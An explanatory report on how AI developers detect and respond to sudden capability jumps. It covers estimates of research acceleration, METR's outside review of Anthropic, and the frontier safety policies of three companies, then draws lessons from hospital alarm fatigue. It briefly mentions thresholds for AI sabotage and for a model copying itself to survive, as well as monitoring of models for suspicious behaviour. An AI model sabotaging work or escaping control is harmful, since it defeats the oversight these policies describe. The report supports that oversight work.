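where L is how much faster people work, C is the growth in computing power for experiments, and a is how much of progress depends on people. Redwood's best guess for a is 0.55, though it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. It also assumes that better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the other third, which faster researchers don't affect. With C held at 1, a fourfold L speeds up research by about 2.1 and overall progress by 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75.

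The table applies this model to both productivity figures. The first row uses the value of a that would make Anthropic's 40-fold estimate correct.

| Value of a | Progress if staff are 1.55× as fast | Progress if staff are 4× as fast | Speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08× | 1.28× | 39× |
| 0.3 | 1.09× | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.18× | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 1.24× | 2.09× | 3.7× |

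Anthropic's conclusion that progress had not doubled holds in three of the four rows even with the full fourfold gain, and it holds easily in all four with Redwood's lower figure. The claim about the safety margin looks much weaker. On Redwood's best guess, a true fourfold gain would need to grow by only about a third to double progress. Redwood notes that in a separate model from the AI Futures Project, doubling progress would take about an eightfold gain, which is still far below 40. Anthropic may have good grounds for a lower value of a, but it hasn't published them.

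Outsiders can check only one of the four arguments, the one about timing, and it depends on the interviews for support. The conclusion may well have been right in April, but the evidence for it was mostly private. Anyone assessing an alarm about the next model could not safely assume the tenfold margin.

### When false alarms teach the wrong lesson

The most public example of a claim that shrank when checked came from OpenAI. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president there, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a website listing the problems, marks one as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

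GPT-5 had still done something useful, since obscure papers are hard to find. The mistake was claiming that nobody had solved these problems before. Re-running the model or checking the proofs for errors wouldn't have exposed that mistake, but a message to Bloom would have. Triage therefore has to test the specific claim the person made.

Anyone who remembered that episode had reason to be sceptical of the next announcement, but within about a year such scepticism would have led them to miss real jumps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's unreleased model followed in November. Both problems had clearly been open, so the important check was whether the proofs were correct. Software can check that reliably, but it doesn't check whether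 a proof is new.

A run of false alarms is only weak evidence that the next claim will be false too. Suppose a team has investigated ten claimed breakthroughs and all were mistaken. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next claim is real. That is still above the 4% trigger for a full hold in the earlier ladder. Getting below 4% would take 24 false claims in a row, and the rule assumes that the chance never changes. If the ten claims were about last year's model, they are even weaker evidence about a much stronger one. The team should keep the checks it learned from past mistakes but estimate the odds again for each new model.

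### An outside opinion

METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. For its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR had broader access to data but didn't test the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen staff and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

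Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore question how Anthropic interpreted its scores, but it couldn't re-run the tests or look for cheating itself. If a fault in Anthropic's benchmarks had inflated the scores, it would also have affected METR's main calculation. METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

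Most of the team agreed with the headline finding that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the baseline. The main calculation, based on AECI, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

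Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean the doubling is partly an illusion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. On that estimate, if progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% is an outside judgement, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus about AI's share.

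Productivity estimates had risen too. In informal Slack polls, staff put the speed-up from their best internal model at about 12-fold in October, three times the spring figure. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under Redwood's formula, with Redwood's best guess for a, a 12-fold speed-up would make progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR thought plausible. More likely, the polls overstate the gain or people matter less to progress than Redwood assumes.

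The assessment also showed how much a summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, judged it more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. With this much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2.03 are the same result, but only 2.03 crosses the threshold. A developer reporting an alarm should therefore give the estimate and its range, as well as whether the threshold was crossed.

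Readers can't check the redacted evidence, which includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations," and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. The redactions make it hard to assess one of METR's more worrying conclusions, highlighted by Mowshowitz, that it saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further.

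There were also limits on METR's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It disclosed all of this, and an evaluator can do little more when the company controls the evidence.

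The British Parliament has since asked to see that evidence. In a letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the unredacted report, while acknowledging that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

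## What do company safety policies require when a threshold is reached?

An alarm that passes these checks has no automatic effect. The company's response depends largely on its *frontier safety policy*, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have such a policy.

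Each policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model can reach a threshold on schedule, or jump far ahead of its trend and still be well short of one. A jump matters under these policies mainly because it leaves the company less time to prepare than it had planned.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for models that help people with basic technical training and one for models that can substitute for world-leading specialists. The third covers AI systems with enough access to sensitive work that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The fourth, automated R&D, is the most closely tied to capability jumps.

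Anthropic will consider the automated R&D threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The doubling of pace described earlier also meets the threshold if it seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of such progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. An earlier pace counts as sustained for this comparison only if it lasted at least three model generations.

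Since October 2024, Anthropic has used all the available evidence to argue whether a model has reached this threshold, so no test score triggers it. The company doesn't choose tests in advance because its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That was probably sensible, given how quickly models saturated its tests of research ability. But it means that the company's own experts decide what counts as an alert.

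Those experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. At least 200 employees see the full report, and the public gets a redacted version.

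A capability jump can easily happen between reports. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using the day after that date might not be covered for seven months. To close this gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start at that determination rather than at the first signal, and the triage in between has no deadline. If triage takes six weeks, the public may not hear about the jump until ten weeks after the first signal.

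Once the automated R&D threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and have its Risk Reports reviewed externally. None of these measures requires it to stop training. Its policy also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, including that developers make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

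Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the change, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

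Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving a model past the automated R&D threshold: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk better than Anthropic has. Both require good information about rivals, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

### OpenAI

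OpenAI published Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Version 2 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical threshold could open up new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

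OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic can count a doubling it only expects. A tripled pace would pass Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's, so the same jump could trigger very different duties at the two companies.

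OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a score that, if reached, suggests the model may be near a threshold. Where needed, they follow with deeper testing, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends what to do. The CEO or a designee makes the decision, which the board can reverse. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI publishes its findings when it releases a model. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

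OpenAI tested that last rule in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a few days of evaluations of Astra, an upcoming model. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber ability, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It told the public the next day.

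OpenAI tightened security around Astra, monitored all of its work as an agent, including in training, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which leaves room for a narrower pause even though its framework might seem to require a full halt, but it didn't explain how it had applied the rule. It still acted impressively fast, taking one day for a step that Anthropic's policy allows 30 days to complete.

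The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework as not "much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. That gap matters most in a case like Astra's, where the company continues with a model under new safeguards and must judge for itself whether they are good enough.

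### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to a conventional alarm system. It calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an *alert threshold* a little below each one, leaving a gap called the *safety buffer*. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert can be based on expert opinion as well as on *early warning evaluations*, which test for specific dangerous abilities.

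Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, staff compare checkpoints, typically at the end of a post-training run, with the last one they fully assessed. They repeat the full assessment if the gain in capability could undermine the earlier case for safety. The company's framework allows for checks throughout development but sets no schedule, so an unexpectedly capable checkpoint halfway through pretraining might not be checked.

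When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company judges how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards. If the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense after a false alarm, since a threshold set too low would keep triggering alerts. But it also lets the people who receive an alert raise the threshold because the alert is inconvenient. A public log of every change, with the score that prompted it, would make misuse much easier to spot.

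For weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only for external releases. For automated research, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses, such as having a model do AI research. The critical level for research acceleration is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." The framework gives no number, so readers couldn't tell whether the company had reached that level even if they knew its pace had doubled.

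The framework also doesn't name who decides. Version 2 listed several review councils, including an AGI Safety Council, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function." *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks, but calls the governance section thin. Google DeepMind aims to tell government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it doesn't promise to notify them of an alert.

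| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular check** | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Tests before release | Full assessment before first release; later versions compared with it |
| **Alert** | Expert judgement | Test scores, then expert review | Alert threshold below each critical level |
| **Who decides** | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Unnamed "governance function" |
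| **What follows** | Planned safeguards; delay in two situations | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Response plan |
| **Who outside hears** | Public, through redacted reports | Public, at release | Government, in the most serious cases |

### Who can challenge the decision?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the CEO has the final say in ordinary cases and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend a halt but can't impose one. Anthropic's trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. This gives it some independent power, but it normally receives the report after the CEO has approved it, so a challenge would have to reverse a decision already made. Anthropic staff can also report policy breaches anonymously.

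*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria include whether a company keeps comparing its measurements with thresholds set in advance and whether it has people whose job is to challenge management. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to specify a capability that would make them pause development.

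The scores predate the 2026 versions, and they rate companies' written policies, not their practice, which may be better or worse. For example, OpenAI responded to Astra faster than its framework required. Still, a written rule has one advantage over good practice, because an employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can point to it.

### How wide the safety buffer has to be

Suppose the best score rises 14 ECI points a year and staff run the tests every three months. A best score that just misses the alert threshold at one test will be 3.5 points higher at the next, so the buffer has to exceed 3.5 points plus an allowance for measurement error. If progress doubles in speed, the buffer has to exceed 7 points plus the same allowance.

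If a score has a typical error of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example, covering 95% of the cases in which the test reads too low adds another 2.5 points to the allowance. If safeguards take two months to build, the model's successors gain another 2.3 points in the meantime, or 4.7 at the doubled pace. Altogether, the developer needs a buffer of about 8 points at the normal pace and about 14 at the doubled one.

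A sudden jump can take a model across the whole buffer before the next test. With the 8-point buffer, suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold and its successor, three months later, scores six points above the trend. The successor is 9.5 points higher than its predecessor, so it is already past the capability threshold when a test first raises an alert. With monthly tests, the same jump would produce a gain of about 7 points, leaving the successor below the capability threshold, but by less than the measurement error. More frequent testing reduces the time that a jump goes unnoticed, but it can't make the jump smaller.

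A 14-point buffer would be wide enough for this jump, but at the normal pace the alert would go off a year before any model reached the capability threshold. After eleven months under an active alert, staff might not treat it as urgent in the twelfth. A developer with a wide buffer therefore probably needs a second alert close to the threshold that triggers a stronger response.

Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. That is a good rule, but if the pace doubles, it will take several models to establish that, and the buffer will be too narrow in the meantime. It would be safer to size the buffer for twice the current pace from the start.

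Under its first policy, Anthropic tested models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and kept a sixfold buffer. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If it grows 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months. Tests therefore become more frequent when growth speeds up, even if nobody notices the change, provided that the company measures effective compute accurately. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations couldn't yet support so precise a number. It may be right, but a rough buffer can still be useful, and the company didn't replace the figure with another.

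### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each faced this uncertainty in 2025 and chose to act. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set than any earlier model had needed. They included filters to block dangerous help with weapons and, to make the model harder to steal, limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. But it had clearly ruled this out for every previous model, and it could no longer do so for Opus 4.

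In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI called this a precautionary approach, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had already set out plans for stronger safeguards in June, as its models approached the High level.

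Under the formula that weighs misses against false alarms, this standard sets a low trigger. For example, a company that must be 95% sure a model is below a threshold will act on a 5% chance that it isn't, which is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Neither company has published a number, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt would trigger action.

The standard also has a practical weakness because it doesn't distinguish between a strong model and saturated tests, either of which can leave a company unable to rule out a threshold. If the tests are saturated, every later model will set off the alarm too. That is tolerable when the response is filters and better security, which the company can leave on, but it would be much harder to tolerate if the response were a pause in training.

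Anthropic's current wording for automated research moves away from the rule-out standard. From October 2024, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds. Under version 3.4, the automated R&D threshold counts as met if the company determines that it is. METR, as reported earlier, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed that threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. That much doubt would probably have been enough to act under the older standard, but it wasn't under the new one.

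Anthropic made the determination on 10 November, in an amendment to the documents for its planned share sale. According to Zinner, the company said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a system card published a day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's finding covers only that model. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already concluded from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

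An alarm works better if it counts expected progress, because by the time benchmark scores show that the pace has doubled, the research behind those scores is already over. In the same filings, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

A determination based on forecasts is harder to check. The filing didn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expected, and Anthropic had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The 30-day deadline for a separate analysis applies to a model that staff are already using, so a finding about expected models doesn't clearly trigger it. Anthropic says more reports will follow, and its policy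 requires the next Risk Report by February 2027, within six months of the August one.

### Can companies move their own thresholds?

A company that writes its own thresholds can change them as its models get close, and critics can point to the timing of some of Anthropic's changes. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Mythos Preview went into wide internal use. Version 3.1 changed the definition of the automated R&D threshold five days before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

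These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and released models frequently, so some changes were bound to fall close to a release. Version 3.0 was also a large rewrite that must have taken months.

Anthropic also gives reasons for the individual changes. It excluded insiders because the main danger from Opus 4's weapons knowledge was that many users might get past the filters, not that one employee might steal the model. In July 2026 it changed the automated R&D threshold again, so that an AI speedup doesn't count if other factors slow research by the same amount. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, and admitted that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize." The change makes the threshold harder to meet, but it is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose.

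OpenAI's most disputed change was to stop tracking persuasion, which had been a category in its first framework, Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that the risks of persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the old Critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That extreme case is still worth measuring, even if society may well need to handle everyday persuasion by other means. Because the framework has no test or threshold for persuasion, a jump in this ability would not raise an alarm under it.

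OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The case for this resembles Anthropic's case for dropping its pause, which is that one company's restraint achieves less if others don't share it. But several companies could each loosen their rules by pointing to the others.

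Companies generally reply that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone knew what dangerous models would look like, and that keeping a bad threshold would protect nobody. This argument has some merit. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen was dangerous enough to need them. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes each new version with a list of differences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on each threshold that changed since the previous report.

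In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated R&D threshold, even though it had revised the definition twice that year. This is the best evidence against the suspicion that companies will always revise a threshold to avoid meeting it. The consequences of meeting the threshold had changed more than the definition. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By the time it met the threshold, its commitments were mostly to research, monitoring and reports.

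Outsiders should therefore watch what a threshold requires at least as closely as how the company defines it. As a simple precaution, a company that changes a definition could keep applying the old one for a year and publish both results. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why crossing the old one is no longer a concern.

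## Do people stop responding after repeated false alarms?

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the people who receive the alarm no longer take alarms seriously. Aesop's fable suggests that false alarms have this effect, and Paté-Cornell's model of warning systems allows for it. The evidence is mixed. Nurses seem to respond more slowly when alarms are very frequent, but studies of tornado warnings have had conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

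People use the term *alarm fatigue* for several different problems, and *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition even in that field. Staff may have more alarms than they can deal with, even if all of them are true. They may distrust an alarm that has often been wrong. They may also get used to a rising baseline, so that a result that would have worried them a year ago now seems normal. Sending fewer alarms would relieve the overload, and a more accurate test would reduce the distrust, but neither would help staff who have got used to a rising baseline.

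### What nurses hear

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 patients in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 187 in a twelve-hour shift, or about one every four minutes.

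Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the true ones needed no treatment either. Of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 502 were real. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device quickly stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

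A few fixable faults caused many of the alarms. One patient set off 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. The heart signal was weak in six of that patient's seven traces, but the software could have counted the beats correctly from the seventh. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 while the alarm limit stayed at 130, which helped produce 211 alarms an hour for six days. An AI developer with too many false alarms should count them by source before raising every threshold, since most may come from one badly configured test.

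Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how quickly nurses responded to them. The evidence of harm comes mainly from accident reports. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes 98 alarm-related events that US healthcare organisations reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. In a separate case from 2010, a man with a head injury had a racing heart and falling oxygen levels, but staff did not respond for an hour, until another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

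The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in such events. But it warns that reporting is voluntary and that the figures can't show how often these events happen. Some other causes have little to do with fatigue. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, but in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 the alarm wasn't audible everywhere it needed to be.

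### Do nurses slow down?

Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found few direct tests of whether people stop responding after repeated false alarms. Their *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found 32 relevant studies of hospital monitors, of which only two compared the number of alarms with how quickly nurses responded.

One of the two, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, took place on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest, and 42.3 seconds for those in between. The difference was only just statistically significant. Exposure to false alarms itself had no detectable effect, which fits nurses being overloaded better than nurses distrusting the alarms. The other study, by Bonafide and colleagues, found that nurses at a children's hospital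 responded more slowly the more alarms needing no action they had heard in the previous two hours.

Neither result proves that nurses had become less vigilant. A restless child can set off one false alarm after another, and a nurse who has just checked on that child may reasonably take longer to go back. A nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also be busy at another bed. To separate these explanations, a study would have to vary the number of false alarms at random, which is hard to do with real patients.

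Bonafide's team later filmed 551 hours of care, involving 38 nurses and 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and that the statistically adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that it was 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. The nurses still responded to alarms, but had learned which ones needed a fast response.

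That kind of sorting can be sensible. In San Francisco, 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, were false, compared with 95% of those for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment. Sorting becomes dangerous when a serious event sets off an alarm that staff have learned to treat as minor, as a new kind of capability jump easily could.

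Response times in the filmed study also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. Ordinary tiredness or the accumulated effect of the alarms could explain the rise. The researchers suspected that long-term exposure to unimportant alarms mattered more than exposure in the previous few hours. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (a small 2025 survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital) doesn't support this idea. It found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

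### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can respond to this problem by reducing the number of alarms, but some ways of doing so make patients less safe. Paine and colleagues describe a 1997 randomised trial in a recovery unit, where staff set the blood-oxygen alarm to go off at 85% instead of the usual 90%. This cut the number of alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen. Lowering the limit had only moved the alarm along its ROC curve, so there were fewer false alarms but less protection.

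The researchers also used the trial's data to estimate what would have happened if each alarm had waited 15 seconds before sounding. The delay would have removed about as many alarms, because brief dips often correct themselves, but warnings of sudden, severe drops would have come later. An AI developer makes a similar tradeoff when it re-runs a surprising test before telling anyone. The second run removes lucky scores with little effort, but if the jump is real, other staff may be using the model in the meantime.

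One hospital combined wider alarm limits and alarm delays with continuous monitoring of a whole group of high-risk patients. Afterward, it had four alarms per patient per day and fewer emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care. But the extra monitoring alone could explain the improvement, and the study didn't report how many alarms there had been before.

Better training may help a little. In a before-and-after study of a manual for intensive care nurses, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses handled properly rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Nurses still mishandled more than half of the alarms by ignoring them, silencing them without investigating or responding late. Hospitals haven't found an easy fix. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) notes that alarm safety was on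 the list of US national patient safety goals every year from 2014 to 2025.

### An alarm that was both noisy and insensitive

Bedside monitors at least catch most of what they look for. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to predict a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and that 12% of its positive predictions were correct (its positive predictive value). The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, so a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

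For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would therefore flag 33, along with about 242 patients who didn't have it. Changing the threshold can't fix an alarm that performs this badly. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) gives a worse figure from the same study, about 109 alerts per true case. A positive predictive value of 12% means about eight flagged patients per true case, so the larger number presumably includes repeated alerts about the same patients. A developer should also count alerts separately from the events they flag, because if ten dashboards flag one checkpoint, staff may receive ten messages but have only one alarm to investigate.

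Accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the area under the curve in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested Epic's updated version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. The updated model's positive predictive value was still low, and staff still received many alerts.

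These studies measured the model's accuracy, not whether staff grew tired of its alarms. They show that alarms for a rare condition can remain hard to believe even after the test improves. They also suggest that a developer should recheck its alarms on each new generation of AI models, just as a hospital should check a prediction model on its own patients.

### Matching the odds

The idea that false alarms breed complacency is often called the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a book about it in 1984. Later experiments by Bliss found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is (summarised in Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). If they believe that one alarm in ten is real, they respond about one time in ten.

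Matching the share of alarms you respond to with the share that are real works badly for rare and dangerous events. Suppose that ten of 100 alarms are real, and count each needless response as one unit of harm and each missed event as 50. Someone who responds to all 100 alarms makes 90 needless responses, for 90 units of harm. Someone who matches the odds by picking ten alarms at random will, on average, make nine needless responses and miss nine real events, for 459 units. Ignoring every alarm would cause 500 units, so matching the odds is nearly as bad as having no alarm.

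The nurses in the filmed study did better than this because they could tell some alarms apart. If staff at a developer get only a warning, they can judge it only by the alarm's past record, which is another reason to include the probability of a jump in the warning.

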